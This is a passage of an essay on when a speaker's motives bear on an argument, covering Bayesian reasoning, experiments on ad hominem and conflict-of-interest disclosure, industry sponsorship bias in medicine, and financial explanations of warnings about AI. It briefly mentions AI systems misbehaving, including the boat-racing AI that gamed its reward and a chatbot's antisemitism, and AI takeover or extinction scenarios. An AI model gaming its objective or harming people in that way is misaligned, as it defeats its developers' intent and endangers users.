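Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, makes the problem exact with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each heads, taken alone, doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. How far the whole report should move a listener depends on how the reporter chose those three flips:

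- If he picked three flips at random before looking, the report multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 8.
- If he would have picked out three heads from any series that had them, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.4, because even a coin that favours tails usually lands heads at least three times in ten.
- If he reports every heads and leaves out every tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the report multiplies the odds that the coin favours *tails* by 16.

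A motive can be relevant to an argument even when every statement in it is true, because it helps the listener guess how the speaker chose the statements. For example, a listener can believe what Jack Clark said about the boat-racing AI without trusting him, but can't tell how often AI systems behave like that without knowing how many experiments he could have chosen from. Similarly, a fair test of Huang's remark that people who predict catastrophe have a horrible track record would include the catastrophe predictions that came true and the reassuring predictions that failed.

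When a speaker selects which arguments to present, a weak argument for a claim can even count against it. Hahn and her co-authors, who are psychologists, studied this "damned by faint praise" effect, in which weak support for something makes people think less of it. A job reference that mentions only the applicant's punctuality and politeness is bad news if the referee would have mentioned any greater strengths. Similarly, if a well-funded campaign with every reason to find the best case for danger produces only feeble arguments, listeners may reasonably lower their estimate of the danger. They also need to believe that the campaign looked hard and would have used anything better, because its motive alone would not justify the lower estimate.

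### O'Neil, Alexander and Hoffman

In "Know Thy Futurist" (Boston Review, October 2017), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil sorted futurists by whether they worry about the future and whether they expect a singularity, a point at which technology improves so fast that it transforms existence. She wrote that the cheerful believers in a singularity are mostly rich white men who "have never been oppressed". The worried believers include Yudkowsky's followers and some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. She found them sympathetic but "woefully simplistic" about current problems. She described enthusiasts who do not mention a singularity as a sales force for industry. The remaining group, her own, worries about software that already filters job applicants and influences prison sentences. She described its members as mostly women, gay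 men and people of colour, with no money and little influence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, responded angrily in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). He complained that O'Neil told readers what to think about the future but never made "a real argument for it". In his reading, she considered three of the groups wrong because they contain too many privileged white men, and the fourth right because it does not. She described everyone's wealth, sex and teenage reading, but gave no reason why a singularity would or would not happen. He also denied that the groups were enemies. He argued that people who worry about climate change do not split into one camp worried about flooded cities and a hostile camp worried about more frequent hurricanes, and that a recent AI conference had discussed both biased algorithms and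 superintelligence.

Alexander was most appalled by O'Neil's remark that, for the average person, there is no difference between a singularity and being on the losing side of today's automated decisions. He replied that the average person will notice if a singularity goes badly, because he will be "very, very dead". Whether that is likely is a separate question. O'Neil focused so much on who held the belief that she misjudged how much it would matter if it were true.

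The best reply to Alexander is that O'Neil stated her purpose, which was to understand futurists' "motivations and backgrounds", however unscientifically, because they have money, political power and access to important algorithms. Anyone deciding who should control a technology needs to know about those people's motives and backgrounds. O'Neil also supported her own view by listing ways software already treats people unfairly. Alexander's complaint is fair where she dismisses other groups' predictions, but it does not apply to the whole essay.

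Ben Hoffman, another blogger, made this reply and went further in "Defense Against Discourse". He agreed that O'Neil had not engaged with futurists' arguments and that this was a problem, but he thought she might be right not to. He suggested that in most people's experience, someone who makes an abstract argument is more likely to be gathering allies than describing the world, so for them taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". His example was the founding of OpenAI. He wrote that nearly every credible argument about the dangers of AI implied that the company's original mission was exactly the wrong thing to do, so anyone who had relied on those arguments to predict the actions of people worried about AI would have been badly misled.

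Hoffman called this attitude "really, really sad" and "almost a fully general defense against discourse". But he did not expect sneering to cure it, because people have good reasons for their distrust. He thought those who want a hearing should show that they deserve one through costly signals, which are acts that would demand too much of someone who did not mean what he says.

As one of Hoffman's own readers pointed out, refusing to be persuaded can be sensible for someone who cannot evaluate the arguments, but O'Neil never said that she couldn't. She confidently sided with one of the four groups. Distrust does not justify taking a side, because a likelihood ratio of 1 gives a listener no reason to give up the opinion she already had for her allies'. O'Neil's allies may have motives too. People who study biased algorithms have a stake in which problem gets the attention and the jobs, and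 O'Neil herself complained that new data science institutes were not hiring enough of them.

The OpenAI example also proves less than Hoffman needs. If people's actions do not follow from their arguments, listeners should doubt that the arguments explain the actions, but the arguments may still be good. Hoffman gives ordinary people an excuse for not listening to clever strangers, which most of them need because nobody has time to examine every argument. The excuse is much weaker for a legislator with a staff and a year to investigate, or for an essayist who has chosen to write about the subject.

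### How people discount interested speakers

In many experiments, people have adjusted for a speaker's reliability roughly as Bayes's rule requires. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a model in which an expert's verdict counts for more when she is both knowledgeable and trustworthy. In two experiments, the model broadly matched participants' ratings of how convincing a claim was. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument content and argument source*, found that an argument's quality and its source's reliability multiply each other's effect, as Bayes's rule predicts. One test used either facts and figures or anonymous opinions to support the claim that a fictitious sports drink was good, and attributed them to either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The more reliable source strengthened good arguments more than weak ones.

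Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior model*, measured how much ad hominem arguments change what people believe. According to one theory of argument, people apply rules of discussion much like a court's rules of evidence, so an attack on the speaker that breaks those rules should not change what listeners believe about the conclusion. The theory could not explain the results. People were "extremely sensitive to the epistemic relevance of evidence", meaning that they responded to a fact about the speaker according to how much it bore on the truth. Bhatia and Oaksford doubted that jurors could stop doing this when a judge told them to ignore a witness's bad character.

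Other experiments are less flattering. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues showed 439 students and then 199 American adults a series of unfamiliar scientific claims. In one, a Dr Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group. Others read that he had fabricated data, that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that his colleagues considered him sloppy. The table gives the average change in support for such claims on a six-point scale.

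| What participants read about the scientist or the study | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| He fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| He fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| He had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| His university had low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| His colleagues considered him sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

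The differences among the first four rows were not statistically reliable, so a conflict of interest did about as much damage as proof that the study was flawed or fraudulent. This may be rational, since the participants saw no data and had little to go on except the scientist's word. But sloppiness had no reliable effect, and under Bayes's rule it should have, because careless scientists also report effects that are not there. People seem to react strongly to bad motives and hardly at all to incompetence, which may help explain why both sides of the AI dispute talk so much about money.

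People can discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the bias. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure, and some of them earned more when the guess was too high. Participants who knew this discounted the advice, but not enough, partly because advisers exaggerated more once their interest was disclosed. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain (2012) explain in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that these participants earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict. They add that patients readily believe that payments influence doctors in general, but not their own doctor.

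People also mistakenly treat an unreliable source's support for a claim as evidence against it. Collins and colleagues asked 99 people, mostly recruited through a Swedish university, how convincing they found various claims, then asked again after naming someone who had made them. On an eleven-point scale, belief rose by 1.8 points when the source was reliable, such as a clinical nurse, and fell by 0.7 points when the source was unreliable, such as a drug addict recommending valium for a cough. In a second experiment, with 79 people online, unreliable sources lowered belief by 1.7 points. Some participants may have reasoned, as with faint praise, that a good cough remedy would have better people recommending it. Otherwise they went too far, since a drug addict's opinion of valium is no reason to think that it doesn't work.

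In a related experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard a surprising claim then rated the speaker as less reliable, by 1.1 points on average. When the experiment was repeated online, the effect was too small to be sure of. Lowering one's opinion of the speaker is reasonable up to a point, since someone who says that the Earth is flat gives listeners a reason to doubt whatever he says next. But listeners should not then use their lower opinion of him as a further reason to reject the same claim, because they would be counting its implausibility twice. Huang came close to this when he inferred ulterior motives from warnings that made no sense to him. Collins and colleagues point out that two camps could move apart without anyone lying or being caught in an error, because each would trust the other less every time it heard something unexpected.

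### Four tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked which experts a layperson should trust, and other philosophers have since proposed ways to decide. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers the hardest version of the problem, in which all the experts may have interests of their own, or nobody knows which ones do. He suspects this is the usual situation. It is common in AI, where many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that sell them.

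Explaining a claim by the speaker's motive implies that the speaker would have said much the same thing whatever the facts were. Listeners cannot look up the probability that a particular speaker would have given a false alarm, but they can check other consequences of the explanation. Four questions are especially useful, and they apply equally to warnings and reassurances.

A motive cannot explain why someone first adopted a view if the view came before the motive. If a researcher was already publishing warnings about AI when nobody would pay her for them, her present salary cannot be what first convinced her. The same is true of an investor who argued for faster technological progress before he owned any shares in technology companies. Old articles and emails can often show which came first. The motive may still have an effect now, because someone who reached a view honestly may find it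 hard to give up once his income depends on it. Showing that the view came before one motive also doesn't rule out others, such as an anxious temperament that was there from the start.

To judge whether a motive explains a view, it is useful to compare how common the view is among people who have the motive and among equally knowledgeable people who do not. If only people who raise money from warnings believed in the danger, that would be suspicious. Finding one retired professor who agrees with them would not settle the matter, since nearly every view has a few disinterested supporters. The people without the motive must also have thought about the question for themselves, because their agreement adds little if they are repeating what the interested people told them.

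One test of whether a motive explains a view is whether the view varies with the size of the stake. If owning shares in AI companies makes people calm about AI, those with the most shares should be the calmest, other things being equal. Medical researchers use a simpler version of this test when they compare drug trials that the manufacturer paid for with trials that it did not. But beliefs also affect stakes, because people who expect AI to go well are more likely to buy the shares. Cases where someone's stake changes for reasons they did not choose are therefore more informative. If an executive's worries disappear in the month that his company gives him shares, and no new evidence about AI has come out, the shares are a good explanation.

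One test is whether the speaker has acted against the supposed motive. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic when he issued his warning, so anyone who attributes the warning to his salary has to explain why he gave that salary up. It would be similarly hard to argue that an investor cares only about money if he supported a safety rule that lowered the value of his own shares. A critic can suggest another motive, such as fame, but should put it to the same four tests rather than assume that some motive must fit. A sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere than that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

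## How much conflicts of interest distort judgement

A person has a conflict of interest when they would gain from others believing a certain answer, whether or not this sways their own judgement. Researchers can measure how much difference it makes by comparing what people with and without a conflict conclude about the same question. Most of the measurements come from medicine. Some show a modest bias, while in others a reader could nearly have guessed the conclusions from the author's funding.

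### Reviews of passive smoking

One of the largest effects concerns passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. Review articles summarise existing studies, so their writers have to decide which evidence to believe. Of the 106, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), gives the figures for writers with and without ties to the tobacco industry.

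| Authors | "Not harmful" | Other conclusion | Share saying "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

The odds of a "not harmful" verdict were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and got 88.4. The data are compatible with a wide range, from 16 to 476, because only two reviews by authors with ties reached another conclusion. According to the BMJ item, authors with ties were "88 times more likely" to call passive smoking harmless, but this confuses the odds with the probability, which was seven times as high.

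These figures also put a limit on the likelihood ratio. Passive smoking does cause disease: a European study published in 1998 found 16% more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers, according to Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. The table therefore shows how often each group gave a false all-clear. Nobody knows how often they would have given the all-clear if the smoke had been harmless, but it cannot be more than 100% of the time. So a "not harmful" verdict could multiply the odds that smoke is harmless by at most:

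- 1 / (29/31), or about 1.07, if the authors had tobacco ties
- 1 / (10/75), or 7.5, if they did not

A reader who began at 50% should have ended no higher than 52% after a reassuring review by authors with industry ties, but could have reached 88% after one by authors without ties. Barnes and Bero suspected the industry of trying to flood the literature with favourable reviews. Even if the 29 reassuring reviews by authors with ties had been independent of each other, and each had carried the maximum weight, together they would have multiplied the odds by 6.9, which is less than a single reassuring review by authors without ties could have done.

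Reading the reviews carefully might not have helped much. Two assessors scored the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them. The scores did not predict the reviews' conclusions, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect. About three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

The figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. Bero quotes the notes of a 1988 industry meeting in London, which describe a plan to organise teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Whether the industry bought an author's opinion or selected him for it makes little difference to a reader deciding how far to trust his review, but it matters a great deal to anyone who accuses him of selling out.

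### Drug trials and other products

The effect is much smaller in drug trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions. If 60 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

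Part of this gap could arise without bias, since companies may pay for trials of the products they have most reason to expect to work. Lundh and colleagues attributed the gap to bias, but rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Two other reviews indicate how much the effect varies. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* covers 21 studies of guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. These resemble public statements about AI more closely than a drug trial does. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews that sweetener companies sponsored had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding.

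| Works compared | What they favoured | Probability with industry ties, relative to without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking | "Not harmful" | 7.0 | 3.9 to 12.6 |
| Reviews of sweetened drinks | The sweetener | 17 | 2.3 to 127 |
| Drug and device studies, results | The sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Drug and device studies, conclusions | The sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
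| Guidelines, committee reports and opinion pieces | The drug or device | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The effect in the last row was no bigger than in trials, even though writers of opinion pieces have plenty of freedom of judgement. This does not fit the idea that interests matter more when people have more freedom. The tobacco industry may have been unusual in how deliberately it recruited its reviewers. A reader who knows only that a conflict of interest exists cannot tell whether to expect a ratio of 1.3 or 7.

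### How sponsors influence results

Lisa Bero worked on both the passive smoking study and the Cochrane review. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the ways she and her colleagues think sponsors can affect a study. Sponsors can influence the research question, the study's design and conduct, the data analysis, which results the researchers report, and the "spin" they put on their conclusions, and much of this requires no false statements.

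Bero gives examples from tobacco research. Law firms that represented tobacco companies chose research questions that drew attention away from cigarettes, such as how genes, stress or low-protein diets affect disease. In one study of passive smoking, the industry's trade association picked the sites where researchers measured the smoke. A Philip Morris laboratory in Germany found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale. It did not publish this finding but published a study suggesting a link between green tea and lung cancer.

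In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as others to have conclusions that agreed with their own results. A doctor who reads only the last paragraph of a paper may therefore think better of the drug than the data justify. The usual checks for bias did not explain the sponsors' advantage. Sponsored studies even did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

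The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study combined several of these methods. In 1981, Takeshi Hirayama published an influential paper linking passive smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco industry objected that some supposed non-smokers in such research were really smokers, and it paid for the Japanese study to support this objection. A law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published paper named only an industry consultant as its author. Bero writes that Dr Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, reported years later that the paper had left out data. He had kept the full data, and including them changed the conclusion. Readers could not have discovered the omission by checking the published argument, however carefully they did so.

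### Industry ties in AI research

Companies have at least as much opportunity to influence research on AI. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products, and also fund much of the research. In most other sciences that deal with global problems, the industry that governments might regulate does not own the evidence.

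In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and found that 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. There are good reasons for these collaborations, since companies supply data and computing power that universities can't easily afford. The field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, although many journals that publish the same researchers do.

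*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains that an article calling for science-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, who included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The complaint is fair, because readers could reasonably have wanted to know about those ties. *Pitfalls* also compares large technology companies with tobacco companies, which gained from delaying regulation. That comparison is a reason to check whether AI companies do the same, but it does not show how much they distort research.

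None of these works estimates how much conflicts of interest distort judgement. Bosten and Kleinberg counted ties but did not measure their effect on conclusions, and they say that having a conflict of interest is not necessarily a problem. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help separate the effect of the job from the views the researchers already held.

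### Company leaders' forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress allow a more direct test, because the dates for some of them have already passed. Heads of AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting fast progress, because such predictions attract customers and investors. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts their predictions with those of less excited experts. It cites Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Someone who had read the tobacco research might have ignored the executives and believed the average expert.

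For predictions about the following 18 months, this would have been a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Todd, a writer on AI whom many had accused of believing the executives' hype, found that he had been too cautious himself:

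- In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

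The leaders erred in the direction their interests would suggest, so suspicion of their motives was justified. But they were more accurate than people who had much less to gain, and they could see models their companies had not yet released. Interest is also only one source of error. Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a point midway between the faster trend and the slower one.

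A sensible listener would therefore have corrected the leaders' forecasts instead of ignoring them. Todd's rule of thumb is to expect something in six to 18 months if they said it would happen in six. This is more useful than saying that executives exaggerate, because it gives the size of the exaggeration.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an August scorecard, makes the leaders look much less accurate. Only one of its five settled predictions had come true, and the misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger marks a forecast wrong if it misses its deadline, whereas Todd's rule allows for delay and would treat a prediction that comes true a year late as a useful warning. Five much-publicised predictions are also too few to establish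 anyone's accuracy.

A better reason to be careful with Todd's result is that progress was unusually fast in those 18 months, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have done well. The executives' accuracy would be more impressive if they had also predicted a slowdown correctly. They also have some control over the outcomes they predict, because they decide how much to spend and when to release a model.

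A company leader may be good at forecasting test scores, revenue and what next year's models will do, yet have no special insight into whether those models will cause a catastrophe. A good forecasting record does make his warnings about the speed of AI progress more credible, which matters to people who fear that there will be too little time to make AI safe.

### Disclosure and accusations

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it made advisers exaggerate more in the coin-jar experiment by Cain and colleagues. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested two possible reasons for this in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect from listeners. For example, an adviser who expects listeners to subtract a fifth from his figure can add a quarter to it, so that they arrive at the number he wanted. Advisers may also feel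 that having warned listeners entitles them to exaggerate.

Later experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI researcher who owns shares in her employer may believe everything she says, and listeners who learn about the shares still have to guess how much they have affected her judgement.

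Bosten and Kleinberg think a simple statement or checkbox on each paper would go a long way towards solving the problem in their field. The experiments suggest this is too hopeful if it relies on readers to correct for conflicts properly. But disclosure also helps researchers, who could compare thousands of drug trials largely because most trial reports name their funders. If AI papers did the same, someone could eventually calculate a ratio for AI.

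Accusations can have a large effect even when nobody knows how much a conflict of interest affected someone's judgement. In the foot-powder experiment by Barnes and colleagues (a different Barnes from the tobacco study's), learning that a scientist had done paid consulting lowered participants' opinion of the scientist's claim about as much as learning that the study had no control group. The psychologists had expected the consulting to have less effect, since a missing control group always weakens a study. The claims were unfamiliar, so participants had no firm opinions about them, and the same is true of many people when they first hear a technical claim about AI.

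For comparison, sponsorship made favourable drug results about 27% more likely. That justifies caution, but not treating every sponsored trial as if it had no control group. The two figures use different scales, so they can't show exactly how far people overreact. But participants had no information about the likely size of the bias, and critics who mention a motive rarely give any. Anti-vaccine campaigners have made use of this. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites say medical research is full of conflicts of interest.

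### Why AI is harder to measure

Lundh and colleagues could measure the effect of sponsorship because companies and independent researchers had run thousands of comparable trials. Researchers can't do this for forecasts of human extinction, because extinction could happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts. They could study smaller questions instead, for example by comparing companies' safety tests of their own models with outsiders' tests of the same models. But they would need access to the models, which the companies control.

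The direction of the bias is also less clear with AI than with tobacco. Tobacco companies stood to lose sales if people believed that smoke was harmful, so all their interests favoured the same answer. Inside an AI company, alarm about AI may help the sales department but hurt the shareholders, and a safety team may get a bigger budget when its colleagues are worried.

Almost everyone with a financial tie to tobacco gave the same reassuring verdict on passive smoking. Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei both stand to gain a great deal from AI's growth, but Huang dismisses the danger while Amodei wants limits on the industry. The tobacco and drug studies are most relevant to Huang, because they measured how much industry ties favour reassuring claims about a product. They did not examine companies warning that their own product might kill everyone.

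## Money as an explanation of warnings about AI

AI companies warn the public that their own product might kill everyone. Companies rarely say this about what they sell, so some critics have looked for ways the warnings could make the companies money.

### Ng's Halloween letter

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped to found Google's deep learning team and now runs an online school for AI, listed several in a Halloween letter in 2024, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He asked why people who know a great deal about AI worry about "unrealistic dangers", and answered mainly with incentives:

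- Companies that train large models have urged governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release open models, which anyone can download.
- A few entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Frightening people is a cheap way to get attention.
- A company can present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, and a legislator as the one who will protect the public.
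- New rules create customers for businesses that help AI companies to follow them.

Ng also described how people might become alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention, and says something stronger next time. After a few rounds, he feels obliged to stay consistent with what he has said. Anyone can look for this drift by reading a person's old statements in order, but it would be hard to interpret. AI has improved enormously over the same years, so a person who was following the evidence might have become more worried too. Praise could also make someone who is already calm about AI even less worried.

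Near the end of the letter, Ng admits that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", so he says he usually argues about what a policy would do, such as whether it would stifle open-source AI, and avoids speculating about the people who support it. He finds motives useful mainly for empathising with people and predicting what they will do. He also encourages everyone to be open about their own motives, and says he strongly supports the AI community and open source. He does not mention that he runs a fund that builds AI startups, which strict rules might hurt.

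Ng does not follow his own good rule in the letter. He assumes that the dangers are unrealistic and then explains why people believe in them, which is the order C. S. Lewis objected to. But his list of incentives is still useful, because people can write each one out as an argument and check its premises.

### Four arguments about money

The simplest argument concerns people who warn about AI for a living.

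1. Donors who fear AI pay the salaries of people at AI safety charities.
2. The donations would stop if these people announced that the danger was small.
3. People find it hard to give up a belief that their income depends on.
4. So these people would probably keep warning even if the danger was small, and their warnings are weak evidence.

This argument is reasonable, but it covers few people. It does not apply to a professor with a permanent post or to an engineer who could earn more by keeping quiet.

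The argument from hype is about companies.

1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is very powerful.
2. Investors and customers will pay more for powerful AI.
3. AI companies want their money.
4. So the companies would give these warnings whether or not they believed them.

Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI products and plays down their ordinary harms, as Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The inference that these scenarios are advertising is weak, because a company that wants to sound powerful can instead promise to cure cancer, which impresses investors without inviting regulators to shut it down.

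If the warnings were advertising, one would also expect companies to sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described the reverse in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, and that he hears the same people express fear. This is one man's testimony, but he was in a position to know. Wennerberg, who presumes that safety researchers are sincere, complains that they are bad at publicity. His example is a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a chance of "maybe 20%" that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year, but surrounded the figure with dry qualifications.

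Critics who care most about existing harms often make a third argument.

1. The public and legislators have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI is already doing.
3. AI companies would lose money if those harms received more attention.
4. So the companies talk about extinction in order to distract people.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) writes that the debate between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore things such as data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Even if the warnings do distract people and executives do benefit, it does not follow that the executives meant to distract anyone, because a warning can have a convenient effect that nobody intended. The claim that the warnings distract people also needs evidence, since fear of one danger might use up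 people's attention or might make them more suspicious of AI in general.

The last argument is about regulatory capture.

1. Strict safety rules cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one.
2. Warnings about AI make strict rules more likely.
3. Big companies would gain more from losing competitors than they would pay to follow the rules.
4. So big companies give the warnings in order to get the rules.

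Whether the third premise is true depends on the rule. A $50 million licence to train AI models would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but ruinous for a startup. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models may improve would mostly burden the companies that make them, and might not affect a startup two years behind.

The arguments from distraction and capture are also hard to reconcile, since the first is that companies want legislators to leave them alone and the second is that they want legislators to act. A company might want both, for example if it supports weak rules about distant dangers to avoid strict rules about present ones, but critics need to say which they mean.

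Each explanation predicts different results on the four tests described earlier: whether the view came before the motive, whether people without the motive share the view, whether the view gets stronger as the stake grows, and whether anyone has acted against the motive. The table covers the first three.

| Explanation | The warnings should begin | People who should be less worried | People who should be most worried |
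|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and grants | When somebody starts paying for them | Academics and volunteers | Safety staff who could not earn as much elsewhere |
| Hype | When there is something to sell | People with no AI product | Companies that are raising money |
| Distraction | When existing harms draw criticism | Critics of those harms | Companies with the most to hide |
| Regulatory capture | When smaller rivals become a threat | Startups and academics | The largest companies |

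### Salaries at MIRI

The salary argument was discussed in most detail in a dispute that began over other questions. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that warns about AI. They complained that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. They thought the bad behaviour it cites from existing AI systems, such as a chatbot's antisemitism, looked more human than alien. They also argued that developers can make AI safer by releasing successive versions and fixing problems as they appear, as engineers did with cars and planes.

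When effective altruists discussed the essay online, one reader called its arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, given the three men's business. Another reader, who disliked such accusations, replied that this logic "cuts both ways". The second reader wrote that MIRI was paying Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that this money would very likely stop if they announced that the danger was very low.

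Defenders of MIRI answered that these sums were ordinary in the AI industry. One said that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, started at $310,000 to $460,000, with perhaps another $500,000 in equity. Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could go back. Barnett, by contrast, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. A sceptical reader objected that the salaries were still very high compared with those in almost any other charitable or academic research job, and that comparing them with AI companies' salaries only shows how well both sides are paid.

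A person's financial stake in a view is the difference between what they earn by holding it and what they could earn if they gave it up. Someone who is paid $60,000 to warn about AI and has no other prospects therefore has a larger stake than someone who is paid $600,000 but could earn as much doing something else. The readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky and Soares could earn elsewhere. One claimed that their experience was of little use outside MIRI, while others thought that both could easily find well-paid work.

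Both sides also cited their own past. Yudkowsky recalled that MIRI's forerunner originally set out to build advanced AI quickly. In 2001 he realised that making it safe might be a problem, and he told the main donor, who had been funding the fast approach. He changed the institute's course again in the early 2020s, when he concluded that the technical work would not be finished in time and that MIRI should mostly warn the public. He also mentioned a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, made outside MIRI and partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. Barnett pointed to hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onwards in which he had doubted the arguments for AI risk, before he had any plan to start a company.

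Judged by timing, neither man's salary explains how he came to his view. Yudkowsky's first change of course is stronger evidence than his second, because he risked his funding by telling a donor something unwelcome, while becoming more alarmed did not threaten his income. As one reader noted, Barnett's history is better evidence against deliberate deception than against self-deception, because people will sacrifice a lot to keep a coherent story about themselves. This also applies to Yudkowsky's history.

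Barnett himself thought the financial explanation of Yudkowsky's views was "very weak". He said people overestimate how much money influences such opinions and underestimate how much friends and colleagues do. If he is right, critics of either side would learn more by asking who a person spends time with than by looking up their salary.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, the blogger who had defended futurists against Cathy O'Neil, answered the arguments from hype, distraction and capture. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls all of them "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried as experts inside them, the leaders who now give warnings were giving them before they had companies, and the warnings would be an extremely stupid plot to make money.

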